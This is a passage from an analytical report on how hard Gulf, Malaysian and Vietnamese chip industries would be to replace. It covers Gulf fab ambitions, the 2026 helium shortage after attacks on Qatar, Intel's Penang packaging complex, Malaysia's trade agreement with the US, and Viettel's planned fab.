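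Alat confirmed that it had an acting chief executive, and its spokesperson said that its "operations, partnerships, and strategic direction remain firmly in place". In the reply Martin quotes, the spokesperson neither confirms nor denies that Alat has dropped chips. The company has kept its other projects, including a computer plant with Lenovo, a Chinese company in which it invested $2 billion.

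Alat's $100 billion was about seven times the budget for the second phase of India's chip programme, though it also had to pay for robots, lifts and air conditioners. Yet India has a fab under construction, because Tata was willing to own it and PSMC was willing to sell the know-how. Alat was looking for a chipmaker to come to Saudi Arabia, but the most desirable ones already had offers from countries with engineers, suppliers and customers.

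### Would cheap energy and patient money be enough?

Desalination would add little to the cost of a Gulf fab, though people often mention water first among the obstacles. Taiwan gets ten times as much rain as the UAE, according to Cabral's *What will it take for the UAE to become a semiconductor manufacturing hub?* A modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day, or 6.9 million cubic metres a year. Even at $1 per cubic metre, more than the newest Gulf plants charge, the water would cost about $7 million a year, for a fab that costs over $20 billion. The fab would then have to purify the water much further, as every fab in Taiwan does.

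Cheap energy, the Gulf's best-known advantage, would also save a chipmaker relatively little. A leading-edge fab uses about as much electricity as 50,000 homes, or roughly 525 million kilowatt-hours a year at American rates of consumption. If Gulf power were five cents a kilowatt-hour cheaper, the fab would save about $26 million a year. Over ten years, the savings would be little more than 1% of the cost of building the fab.

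Skilled people and suppliers are much harder to obtain. A Gulf fab's owner would have to attract engineers from places like California and Taipei. The owner would also need agreements with the companies that support a fab, which number "literally hundreds", according to Bob Johnson of the research company Gartner. Johnson told Cabral that no newcomer had yet managed this. Companies prefer to build near existing fabs for the same reason. The Gulf would also need foreign governments to license the most advanced machines.

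Iranian attacks during the war damaged petrochemical works, metal plants and data centres around the Gulf. A fab is a large, fixed target, and even a short power cut can ruin the wafers inside it. Chipmakers build abroad partly to reduce their exposure to a war over Taiwan, so the Gulf is now a poor choice. Engineers with families may also be harder to recruit.

Patient capital is the best argument in the Gulf's favour. Such capital helped Samsung, and Mubadala has already shown that it can wait for returns. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, also counts good ports and quick decisions among the UAE's strengths. In October 2025, he and Mark Feathers of the software company Epicor thought the UAE could become a chipmaking hub in five to seven years or more, though Feathers said this would require optimal conditions. Mario Morales of the research company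 IDC expected anything meaningful to take more than a decade.

The faster estimate is plausible only if a company like TSMC or Samsung builds the plant and brings its own process and staff, as TSMC did in Arizona. TSMC needed more than four years there, so a Gulf fab agreed in 2027 might start production in 2032. If that fab were part of a complex as large as the one discussed in 2024, the UAE could eventually become hard to replace. But the Gulf states have offered money for years without persuading either company, and GlobalFoundries shows that money alone doesn't keep a foundry at the leading edge.

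### What fabs do with helium

Helium is the one thing chipmaking needs that the Gulf already supplies in large quantities. Fabs use it mainly to cool wafers during etching, when a hot, electrically charged gas cuts the circuit patterns. Etching takes place in a near-vacuum, which conducts little heat, so the machine feeds helium into the narrow gap between the wafer and a cooled plate to carry the heat away. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and doesn't react with anything in the chamber.

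In practice, fabs have no affordable substitute for helium. Hydrogen conducts heat better, but it burns. Neon is unreactive like helium, but it might be 10,000 times as expensive, according to the physicist Moses Chan in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

Producers get most helium by separating it from natural gas during processing. Qatar collects a lot of it because it is one of the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas. It produced 63 million cubic metres in 2025, a third of the world total, according to Aris (2026), in *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*. Fortune (2026) gives 81 million for the United States, the largest producer, which implies a share of about 43%.

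| Producer | Output in 2025 (million m³) | Share of the world | Share if Qatar's output is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 42% | 63% |
| Qatar | 63 | 33% | none |
| Russia, Algeria and others | about 47 | 25% | 37% |

The big chipmaking countries in Asia relied on Qatar even more than its world share suggests. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium there (The Washington Times, 2026). Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

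### The shortage of 2026

On 2 March 2026 the state company QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied gas after military attacks on its plants at Ras Laffan and Mesaieed, as Caixin's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Adds New Risk to Chip Supply Chain* (2026) reported. Helium production, about 5.2 million cubic metres a month, stopped too. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Missiles hit Ras Laffan again on 18 March and cut Qatar's liquefied gas capacity by 17%, possibly for up to five years, according to Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure*. In *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*, Small (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that some of the damaged helium lines could take years to rebuild.

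Spot helium prices doubled within three weeks. About 200 special containers for liquid helium, worth roughly $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East. In March, Fortune quoted a forecast that the first months would be the worst, because suppliers elsewhere needed those containers to open new routes.

Among other producers, Russia restricted its helium exports in April, although American and European sanctions already kept its helium out of many markets. China banned helium exports on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last. The United States had sold its national helium reserve in 2024. In October it named helium a critical material, which makes more federal finance available to producers, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

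Yet the fabs kept running. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers in all three had avoided broad disruption, but they now depended heavily on the United States (Wang 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*). Qatar Financial Centre had warned that chipmakers could face meaningful constraints if the disruption lasted beyond the summer, and in November about 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing. The chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had heard of no company shutting a plant, although one supplier was rationing deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota.

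### How Qatar does on the replaceability test

Qatar's 33% share of helium output is the same as Samsung's share of HBM, so losing it leaves the same gap of 26% of world output, even if other producers increase their output by 10%. By this measure Qatar was very hard to replace, because other producers would have had to grow by about half to close the gap. They could not do that in 2026, since helium output depends on gas fields and processing plants that take years to develop. Nine months without Qatar removed up to 47 million cubic metres of helium from world supply, equal to three months of total output.

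The fabs escaped the helium shortage mainly because they are not the only users. Chipmakers use very roughly a quarter of the world's helium, and the rest goes to uses such as hospital scanners, welding, rockets, laboratories and balloons. If a third of the supply disappeared and chipmakers kept their full quarter, everybody else would have to manage with 44% less, which would be painful but possible. Helium is also such a small part of a chip's cost that chipmakers can pay almost any price for it and outbid buyers such as balloon sellers. In an HBM shortage, by contrast, AI chipmakers have hardly any other users to outbid.

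Stocks helped at first. SK Hynix said in March that it had enough helium and varied suppliers, and saw "almost no chance" of being affected. Companies rarely disclose the size of their stocks. Stocks can't be the whole explanation for so many months, because liquid helium slowly boils away even in good containers. Fabs can also capture and reuse some of their helium, and a long shortage gives them a strong reason to install the equipment. Hayes said users generally can redesign their equipment to need less. But there is little public evidence of how much recycling saved in 2026, and the switch to American supply probably mattered far more.

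Qatar could in principle withhold helium to put pressure on other countries without losing much money, because it could keep selling natural gas, which earns vastly more. But its customers learned from the 2026 shortage that they can survive a cutoff, and many have new contracts elsewhere. The shortage also showed how little control Qatar has over its own exports, since Iran, not Qatar, caused it by closing the strait.

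Qatar's refusal to supply members of an AI agreement would therefore be expensive for them but not a serious obstacle. Its willingness to supply countries outside the agreement could matter slightly more. China normally buys over half of its helium from Qatar, so if China rejected an agreement, members might ask Qatar to stop selling to Chinese fabs. But China could turn to Russia, and its chipmakers could outbid other Chinese helium users, as chipmakers elsewhere outbid other users in 2026.

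## Could Malaysia move from assembling chips to being hard to replace?

Malaysia already has the chip engineers, suppliers and customers that the Gulf states tried to buy, and those customers have been coming for fifty years. But its plants mostly package and test chips made abroad, and other countries could take over most of that work. Malaysia's best chance of becoming hard to replace is in Penang, where Intel is finishing a complex for the advanced packaging that AI processors need.

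### How Penang became a centre of assembly and test

Penang, an island and a strip of mainland in north-western Malaysia, lost its status as a free port in 1969, and unemployment rose to around 15%. In 1972 the state government opened an industrial zone near the airport where foreign companies could import parts and export products without paying duty. Intel built its first plant outside the United States there. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, Hitachi and Bosch were also among the first companies to arrive.

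These companies kept chip design and wafer production at home, where they had the engineers and the expensive machines. Assembly mainly needed many workers, who sat at microscopes and attached each chip's wires one at a time. Chips are so light that flying wafers in and finished chips out cost little compared with the savings on wages.

Machines later took over most of the wiring, but the companies stayed. By then Malaysian engineers ran much of the work, and local firms supplied many of the tools and parts. Amalina Anuar, a visiting fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, writes in Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector* that the chip industry now supports about 72,000 skilled workers and 7,200 local suppliers. A company that builds a packaging plant in Penang can hire from this workforce right away.

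### What the 13% measures

Malaysia reportedly has 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly and testing, the work that contractors do for other chip companies. The figure covers chips of every kind but excludes the plants that Intel, Infineon and other chipmakers run in Malaysia for their own products. Malaysia's share of all packaging could therefore be higher or lower than 13%, although people often quote the figure as that share, or even as the country's share of all chips.

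Amalina also ranks Malaysia as the sixth-largest exporter of semiconductors. The ranking overstates the country's importance, because the price of an exported chip includes the cost of the wafer, which usually comes from a fab abroad.

If Malaysia's contractors stopped work, rivals would have to grow by 15% to replace them, assuming customers would accept any rival. But China has 38% of the contract packaging of mature chips, and many American customers want to avoid Chinese contractors. If China had the same share of all contract packaging and customers refused to use it, the remaining rivals would have to grow by about 27%. That would take longer, but still not very long for ordinary packaging, since one Indian plant went from groundbreaking to production in 13 months.

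### Four plants that might matter more

Two of the plants below are in Penang and two are in Kulim, an industrial town just across the state border in Kedah.

| Plant | Owner | Technology | Capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Penang | Intel (US) | Advanced packaging | Not published | Early operation, with more tools due in 2027–28 |
| ASE, Penang | ASE (Taiwan) | Contract packaging and test | 3.4 million square feet of floor space planned | Fifth plant open since February 2025 |
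| Infineon, Kulim | Infineon (Germany) | Silicon carbide power chips on 200 mm wafers | Not published | First phase open since August 2024 |
| SilTerra, Kulim | DNeX (Malaysia) 60%, Chinese investors 40% | Mature nodes, mostly 110–180 nm, on 200 mm wafers | About 40,000 wafers per month | Producing |

SilTerra is Malaysia's closest equivalent to TSMC. The government set it up in the 1990s, lost money on it for years and sold it in 2021. Adjusted for its smaller wafers, its capacity is about a third of that planned for India's Dholera fab, and its processes are mostly older than Dholera's. It makes no AI processors and would have to be completely rebuilt to do so.

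Infineon's fab matters more to the AI industry. Silicon carbide withstands higher voltages than silicon and wastes less energy as heat, which makes it useful in electric cars and in the power supplies of large data centres. Infineon plans to make Kulim the world's largest fab for silicon carbide power chips on 200 mm wafers. But the company also makes power chips in Austria and Germany, and companies such as STMicroelectronics and Onsemi sell competing ones. A server maker that lost Infineon's chips would have to redesign its power supplies, which might take a year, but its supply of processors would continue.

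ASE is the world's largest packaging contractor and owns SPIL, one of the companies that take on work when TSMC's packaging lines are full. ASE packages AI processors mainly in Taiwan. It could move some of that work to Penang, where it has the space, but ASE would make that decision, and its customers would have to approve the new site.

### Could an AI processor depend on Penang?

No leading AI processor currently seems to depend on a Malaysian plant. TSMC and its contractors package Nvidia's processors, mostly in Taiwan. Intel assembles and tests many of its general-purpose processors in Malaysia, and AI servers often use one to manage the AI chips. But AMD and several companies that license designs from Arm sell alternatives.

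Intel's new complex could change this. Its packaging method, EMIB, connects chips with small silicon bridges placed only where two chips meet. The bridges use less silicon than the full sheet in TSMC's CoWoS and make very large packages easier to build. A newer version, EMIB-T, also carries power straight to the chips through vertical connections in the bridge.

Intel said in December 2026 that it had tested HBM from three memory makers for use in EMIB-T packages (Kwon, 2026, *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*). One of these packages measures 120 by 120 mm, more than twice the area of the usual 80 by 80 mm, so it can hold more processors and memory. The first EMIB-T customer has finished its design, and Intel has begun making small quantities and plans full production in 2027. Microsoft announced in November that it would use EMIB for its own AI chip.

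Penang's part in this is less certain, because Intel has not said how much EMIB-T work will go there or which customers' chips it will package there. TrendForce reports that the Penang project will cost $7 billion and that the site will sort and prepare chips and handle both EMIB and Foveros, Intel's method for stacking chips. Kwon reports that construction is 99% complete, that a new assembly and test plant called PG18 will officially open in January 2027, and that Intel will spend about $2.7 billion on machines for the complex over the following two years.

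The machine budget allows a rough estimate of capacity. At the start of 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, with 10–20% ($5–11 billion) going to packaging, testing and masks. Intel's $2.7 billion comes to $1.35 billion a year, an eighth to a quarter of TSMC's amount. If TSMC adds 50,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity each year and Intel gets the same capacity per dollar, Penang would have the equivalent of 12,000 to 26,000 wafers a month after two years. That would be about 4–8% of the world total if the total were then around 320,000.

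That is slightly below the 9% at which rivals able to expand by 10% could no longer fully replace a supplier. In a sold-out market, however, rivals could replace almost none of the lost supply. Of the newcomers, Penang has the best chance of becoming hard to replace before the end of 2028, because its building already exists and most competing plants outside Taiwan will open later. TSMC's packaging plant in the United States is due by 2029, according to a DIGITIMES timeline.

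### How long would it take to move the work?

A customer that had designed its chip for EMIB could send it to another EMIB site, but not easily to TSMC, because CoWoS needs a different package. Intel's plant in New Mexico has been running since January 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel reportedly in talks with Google and Amazon over advanced packaging*), and Intel (2026) promotes its American packaging, including EMIB-T, for AI chips. Intel has also set up EMIB at the contractor Amkor's plant in Songdo, South Korea. TrendForce describes this as the first time Intel has outsourced such advanced packaging.

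If New Mexico or Songdo had idle machines, moving a chip there would probably take several months, mostly for testing. If the sites had to order machines, it would take a year or more. A new building would take far longer. Intel announced the Penang project in December 2021 and expected production in 2024, but even an experienced company like Intel needed about five years.

Malaysia would have little say over the move. It could stop work at Penang, but Intel owns the process and decides where to run it. In July 2025, for example, Intel said it would close its assembly and test operation in Costa Rica and move the work to Malaysia and Vietnam. The US government, which acquired about 10% of Intel in August 2025, would want a say too.

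Malaysia also builds some of the machines that chip factories use. Lam Research, an American company whose etching machines help make HBM, has its largest factory in Penang. If that factory closed, new fabs and memory plants would have to wait longer for their tools, though no existing fab would stop immediately. Lam's other factories in the United States and Asia could take over some of the work, but probably not all of it within a year.

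### What the 2021 closures showed

Malaysia's pandemic closures are the best evidence of what happens when its plants stop. In June 2021 the government ordered a national lockdown and let electronics factories operate with 60% of their staff. Outbreaks then shut some plants and production lines completely for days or weeks, including lines at STMicroelectronics' large plant in Muar, in the southern state of Johor.

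Carmakers felt the effects within weeks. Nissan closed its plant in Tennessee for two weeks in August, and Ford stopped making its F-150 pickup in Missouri for a week. Toyota cut its planned worldwide production for September by 40%, largely because of shortages of parts from Southeast Asia.

Yet the world lost little packaging output. A 40% drop in the output of Malaysia's contractors for a month would equal about a day and a half of the world's contract packaging. The damage was so large because a car needs every one of its chips, and carmakers kept small stocks. They also could not switch plants quickly, since the AEC-Q100 standard calls for new tests when a chip's assembly moves. Other packaging companies were already busy because of the worldwide chip shortage.

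The same could happen to AI servers, which contain many power and network chips besides the processors. A sudden halt in Malaysia might delay some servers for a few months. AI companies would be better placed than carmakers were in 2021, because they could outbid other buyers for cheap parts, as chipmakers did for helium.

Customers can move in the long run, but most stayed after 2021. The plants were nearly fully staffed again by that autumn, once most workers had been vaccinated. Intel announced its $7 billion project that December, and Infineon announced its new fab in Kulim two months later. In August 2026, the Dutch chipmaker NXP began building another assembly and test factory with about 500,000 square feet of production space, according to Evertiq's *NXP breaks ground on assembly and test factory in Malaysia* (2026).

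Customers might react differently to a deliberate cutoff than they did to the 2021 closures. They could reasonably treat those closures as an accident that was unlikely to recur, and Malaysia was trying to reopen as fast as it safely could. If the government had stopped exports to win a political dispute, customers would have had a strong reason to build elsewhere. A cutoff could put real pressure on carmakers for a few months, but Malaysia might lose part of its industry as a result.

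### The National Semiconductor Strategy

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched the three-phase National Semiconductor Strategy in May 2024. Malaysia would first modernise its packaging plants, expand its mature-node fabs and build up local chip designers. It would then attract companies that design, make and test leading-edge chips. Finally, it would develop Malaysian companies that could compete with the world's best.

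The government promised at least RM25 billion (about $5.3 billion at the time) in support. It set these main targets:

- RM500 billion (about $106 billion) of investment in the first phase
- at least ten Malaysian companies in chip design and advanced packaging, each with annual revenue of RM1 billion to RM4.7 billion
- at least 100 other Malaysian chip-related companies with revenue approaching RM1 billion each
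- 60,000 highly skilled engineers

The strategy's RM25 billion would cover about a quarter of the cost of one leading-edge fab, and it also has to pay for training and design. The strategy therefore depends on foreign companies for most of the money. The trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said Malaysia had secured about RM63 billion of investment by March 2025, 13% of the target. Much of this might have come without the strategy, since Intel, ASE and Infineon had all planned their expansions before it existed.

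To move into chip design, Malaysia agreed in March 2025 to pay $250 million over ten years to Arm, the British company whose processor designs run most phones. In return, Malaysian companies can use several of Arm's tested designs in their own chips, and Arm will help train 10,000 engineers. The designs could save a start-up years of work, but it would still have to design the rest of the chip, pay a foreign foundry to make it and find buyers.

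In August 2025 the Penang company SkyeChip presented a processor that it described as Malaysia's first for edge AI, which means running AI models inside devices such as cars and robots. The processor is a step beyond assembly, but it doesn't compete with those that train large models. No company has announced a leading-edge fab in Malaysia, so the strategy's second phase is mostly an aspiration. The strategy's strongest result is in packaging, where Malaysia already did well.

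### Does dependence on American technology limit neutrality?

In May 2026 Amalina argued that success in advanced packaging could reduce Malaysia's freedom. She looks at individual industries, whereas governments usually judge neutrality by a country's total trade and investment, which makes Malaysia look balanced between the United States and China. Malaysia's chip plants depend on American design software, on machines from the United States and its allies, and on customers who would be very hard to replace. She calls this structural alignment, meaning that an industry has become so embedded in one power's system that leaving would cost too much.

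The industry is also too valuable for the government to risk. Malaysia sold about RM120 billion of electrical and electronic goods to the United States in 2024, and chips made up half of that. Washington had threatened a 100% tariff on chips, which gave it leverage to seek concessions from Malaysia in other areas.

Amalina expects the pressure to increase in two ways. American controls now cover AI chips and may extend to older types of chip, which would affect the Chinese companies that make them in Malaysia. The National Semiconductor Strategy is also moving Malaysian industry into advanced packaging, where the United States has more control over the technology. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the strategy as partly a way to protect Malaysia from great-power politics, but if Amalina is right, it may leave the country more exposed.

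She also answers the objection that the United States would not pressure a country whose packaging it needs. She thinks a needed supplier still has to accept conditions, and South Korea's loss of the Chinese market for its HBM supports her view. The European Union, India and China might eventually offer Malaysia other sources of chip technology, but she considers these alternatives immature.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

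Amalina's main evidence is the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Anwar and President Donald Trump signed on 26 October 2025. Malaysia accepted an American tariff of 19% on most goods, down from the 24% Trump first announced, and made many concessions in return.

Two articles of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), published by The American Presidency Project, matter most for chips. Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls" that the United States has in force and stop Malaysian companies from weakening them. Malaysia must also cooperate in restricting business with companies on American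 blacklists.

Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) defended these articles in *Frequently Asked Questions about the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), saying that Malaysia would act only on shared concerns, after discussion and under its own laws. That is a fair reading of parts of Article 5.1, which mentions shared concerns and an agreed timetable. It is much less convincing for Article 5.2, which the ministry described as mere cooperation on sensitive goods. That article lets Malaysia use its own regulatory process but clearly requires it to match American controls.

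Amalina, by contrast, overstates Article 3.3 when she says it bars Malaysia from digital agreements that harm American interests. The article only requires Malaysia to consult the United States before making one.

### Is the agreement in force?

The agreement does not appear to be in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In June 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, still described it as unratified, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). Neither government has since announced an exchange of notices.

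By then the US Supreme Court had removed the reason for signing the agreement. It ruled on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose broad tariffs, as Stock recounts in *Malaysia and the United States*. Trump had used that law to impose the 19% tariff. Johari said in March that the agreement was "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). But RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) noted that neither side had sent a formal notice ending it, which left its legal status unclear.

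The court ruled on the president's powers under American law and did not cancel the agreement. If both governments ratified the existing text, Malaysia would still have to match American export controls, even though the tariff it bargained over has lost its legal basis. Malaysia therefore has little reason to ratify unless Washington offers something new.

Washington has meanwhile used other laws to impose tariffs. It applied a temporary 10% tariff after the ruling, and on 24 July it imposed another 10% over forced labour. On 25 November USTR (2026), the US trade representative's office, found that 14 economies had unfair excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed up to 18% more on Malaysian goods, or up to 25% if Malaysia's commitments under the 2025 agreement proved unsatisfactory. Johari replied that total tariffs should stay within the agreed 19%, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised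 us 19pct'* (2026). He later said they could reach 28%, according to The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026). Washington will hold a hearing in January and set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027.

So both governments are still bargaining over an agreement that one of them has called void. This supports Amalina's view that American pressure doesn't depend on one treaty. The Supreme Court's ruling also left intact the president's power to tax chip imports on national security grounds, which was the threat that worried Malaysia most.

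The United States can control much of what leaves Malaysia's advanced plants even without the agreement, because its export rules already apply to those plants and Intel is an American company. Malaysia has also required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, under a rule that does not name any country.

### The case for staying neutral

When Anwar launched the chip strategy, he offered Malaysia as "the most neutral and non-aligned location for semiconductor production". The government argues that companies from rival powers can all build there, which would give each power a reason to keep the country open. Noor (2025), in *When It Comes to Superpower Geopolitics, Malaysia Is Staunchly Nonpartisan*, points out that China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner for almost twenty years, and that American companies are still among its biggest foreign investors.

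The investment record supports this. More than 80 Chinese companies now work alongside American, German and Taiwanese ones in Penang's electronics industry, up from 16 before American controls tightened. Trade with the United States has also grown despite the tariffs. It rose 39.6% to RM378.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026), compared with RM325 billion for all of 2024.

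Neutrality can also put off investors. In August 2026 Anwar said that Taiwan was part of China and appeared to accept that Beijing might use force. Taiwan's foreign ministry warned that such remarks could make Taiwanese companies less confident about investing in Malaysia, including in chips, according to DW's *Malaysia's middle path between China and US faces new tests* (2026). Malaysia has particular reason not to offend Taiwan's ASE if it wants to package AI processors. Chee Meng Tan of the University of Nottingham Malaysia told DW that China wants friendly trading partners and the United States needs Malaysia's factories, so neither gains by pushing Malaysia towards the other.

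Tan is probably right about ordinary chips, because both powers benefit from Malaysia's plants and neither has yet forced it to expel the other's companies. Amalina's argument is stronger for advanced packaging, where a plant can't operate for long without American technology. If AI companies come to rely on Intel's plant in Penang, inspectors working under an AI agreement will need Malaysia's permission to enter it. But Malaysia could not run the plant for a country outside the agreement if Intel and Washington objected.

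## How far can Vietnam and its neighbours climb?

Vietnam entered chip assembly nearly forty years after Malaysia. Intel's plant in Ho Chi Minh City began production in 2010 and is now the company's largest assembly and test site. Vietnam now wants to make wafers too, and Viettel, an army-run telecoms and defence group, broke ground on the country's first fab in January 2026. The site still had no buildings in October. Vietnam's packaging plants are much further along, but none is known to handle AI processors or high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

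### What the plants do now

| Plant | Owner | Investment | Output | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | Intel (US) | About $1.5 billion | More than 4 billion units since 2010 | PC and server processors |
| Bac Ninh | Amkor (US) | $1.6 billion planned | Up to 3.6 billion units a year planned | Multi-chip modules and ordinary memory |
| Bac Ninh (formerly Bac Giang) | Hana Micron (South Korea) | About $930 million planned | Not published | Ordinary memory |
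| Bac Ninh | FPT (Vietnam) | Not published | Up to 300 million chips a year | Testing first, packaging later |

Intel has shipped 4 billion products from Vietnam, generating over $110 billion in exports, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Intel Vietnam ships 4 billion products, generates $110bn in exports* (2026). That is about $27 each, and much of that value comes from design work and wafers produced in other countries. Vietnam Investment Review's *Intel relocates key assembly and testing lines to Ho Chi Minh City* summarises an April report by the managers of the industrial park where the plant stands. They expected its exports to rise by 25% in 2026, to $14.6 billion, partly because Intel is moving work on server chips there from Costa Rica.

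The plant is also taking on Intel's Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake processors, which use the company's newest process, 18A, so Vietnam already handles some leading-edge chips. But these are laptop processors that run small AI models on the device and need no HBM.

Amkor is the company most likely to package AI chips in Vietnam, because it takes on work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do. So far it is expanding that work elsewhere. In July, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay in advance for more Amkor capacity in the United States. In September Amkor raised its planned investment in Arizona to about $12 billion. It has also begun another building for AI packaging in South Korea, according to *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (Evertiq, 2026). The Arizona site will have 93,000 square metres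 of clean room, less than half of what Amkor planned for Bac Ninh, but will cost more than seven times as much. Much of the difference in cost is probably due to the machines, though building in America is also expensive.

Vietnam's closest link to AI chips may be the substrate, the small, dense circuit board on which a packaged processor sits. Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes substrates in Thai Nguyen province, north of Hanoi, and said in 2024 that it was supplying AMD with substrates for data centres. Vietnam may get more such work, since Vietnam Investment Review's *Foreign investors pour billions into Vietnam's semiconductor sector* (2026) attributes new spending on testing, packaging and materials to demand from data centres. But Samsung Electro-Mechanics also has a plant in South Korea, and Ibiden of Japan and several Taiwanese companies sell competing substrates.

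FPT, a software company, designs power-management chips and has just moved into testing. Its plant began trials in November with six production lines (Hsiao, 2026, *FPT starts chip-testing plant trials in northern Vietnam, plans packaging expansion*). Tata's plant at Jagiroad in India is meant to package about as many chips in a week as FPT could test in a year.

Viettel designs more specialised chips. Báo Chính phủ's *Từ thiết kế đến chế tạo, Viettel đầu tư dài hạn* (2026), a government news report, lists two chips for 5G networks, a radio module and a security chip. The security chip uses a 28 nm process, so a foreign foundry must make it. Viettel and FPT also plan to jointly develop AI chips for cameras and drones, according to The Business Times' *Vietnam's domestic chip push gains ground as Viettel, FPT unveil new capabilities* (2026). Like the processor from Malaysia's SkyeChip, these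 chips would not compete with Nvidia's.

### The strategy to 2050

In September 2024 the Vietnamese government adopted a chip strategy with three phases. Its targets are minimum totals for the end of each phase.

| | 2024–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design companies | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Fabs | 1, on a small scale | 2 | 3 |
| Packaging and test plants | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Engineers and other graduates | 50,000 | 100,000 | No number |
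| Annual chip revenue | $25 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |

The strategy favours chips specialised for particular devices, which suits Viettel. It doesn't specify process nodes for the second and third fabs, so Vietnam could meet every target without making a leading-edge chip.

Vietnam had about 60 design companies and 5,000 to 7,000 design engineers by June 2026, the science minister, Vu Hai Quan, told Tuoi Tre News. A separate training programme aims for 15,000 design engineers by 2030, so the country has between a third and a half of that number. Quan also valued the semiconductor market at more than $21 billion. A market's value isn't the same as an industry's revenue, so this figure doesn't show that Vietnam is near its 2030 revenue target, although the two amounts are similar. Intel's exports alone were equal to more than half of the market's value.

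The shortage of local manufacturing is also a problem for designers. Viet Nam News' *Unlocking bottlenecks to domestic production of semiconductors* identifies the step from a finished design to a chip on sale as the industry's critical bottleneck. A small company can't easily pay for a full set of wafers to test one design. In June the science ministry opened a centre to support pilot production, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *National semiconductor centre launched to boost chip research* (2026). The centre will coordinate shared wafers, which let several companies print test chips side by side and split the cost. For now, foreign fabs have to make those wafers.

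### Viettel's fab at Hoa Lac

Viettel's site is in a high-tech park at Hoa Lac, on the outskirts of Hanoi. The table compares the project with Tata's fab at Dholera.

| | Viettel, Hoa Lac | Tata, Dholera |
|---|---|---|
| First node | 32 nm, according to a January presentation | 90 and 55 nm |
| Capacity | Not published | 50,000 wafers per month |
| Source of the process | No partner named | PSMC |
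| Printing machines | In talks with ASML | Memorandum with ASML |
| Cost | About $1.3 billion | About $11 billion |
| Official schedule | Trial production in 2027, full operation by 2030 | Commercial production in mid-2028 |
| Status in late 2026 | No buildings | Under construction |

The best evidence on the plant's progress is a Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Vietnam's first chip plant unlikely to meet 2027 target* (2026). Reporters who visited in October found wild vegetation on the site, and satellite images confirmed that it had no buildings. A person with direct knowledge of the project said it would probably miss the 2027 target, and blamed Viettel's inexperience with fabs and the difficulty of getting government money quickly. Viettel replied that the project was "progressing in line with the established plan and schedule".

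Trial production in 2027 is no longer realistic. Fabs in Southeast Asia have taken an average of 26 months from the start of construction to production, and most of the companies that built them had built fabs before and already had a process to install. At that pace, if construction began in January 2027, production would start in spring 2029. Full output would probably come in 2031 or later.

Viettel could also lose its subsidy because of the delay. In 2025 the National Assembly agreed to pay 30% of the cost of the first fab, up to 10 trillion dong (about $380 million), if the fab entered production before the end of 2030. Thirty per cent of $1.3 billion is about the maximum. India's central government and the state of Gujarat, by comparison, together cover 70% of the eligible cost of the Dholera fab.

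The planned 32 nm node is a strange choice for a beginner. Intel introduced 32 nm around 2010, but TSMC dropped its version and went straight to 28 nm, so few foundries have a 32 nm process to license. The node also requires immersion lithography machines, some of which need a Dutch export licence. Viettel later removed the 32 nm figure from its website, which may mean that it will start with an older, easier node. AsiaOne reports that the talks with ASML cover a deep ultraviolet machine of an unknown type, and that they have lasted for months without a deal or an explanation for the delay.

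At Dholera's cost per wafer, $1.3 billion would buy capacity for about 6,000 wafers per month, or 0.04% of the world's total. The actual capacity would probably be lower because small fabs cost more per wafer.

### A fab for learning

Even 6,000 wafers per month would be far more than Viettel itself needs. Suppose, for illustration, that it installs 20,000 base stations in a year and each needs ten chips of 1 square centimetre. A wafer holds roughly 640 such chips, so with a reasonable yield Viettel would need 350 to 500 wafers, which the fab could process in two or three days. A commercial fab would need many outside customers to fill the rest of the year. Viettel wants to supply the aerospace, telecoms and car industries, where it would compete with Chinese foundries that have far larger plants.

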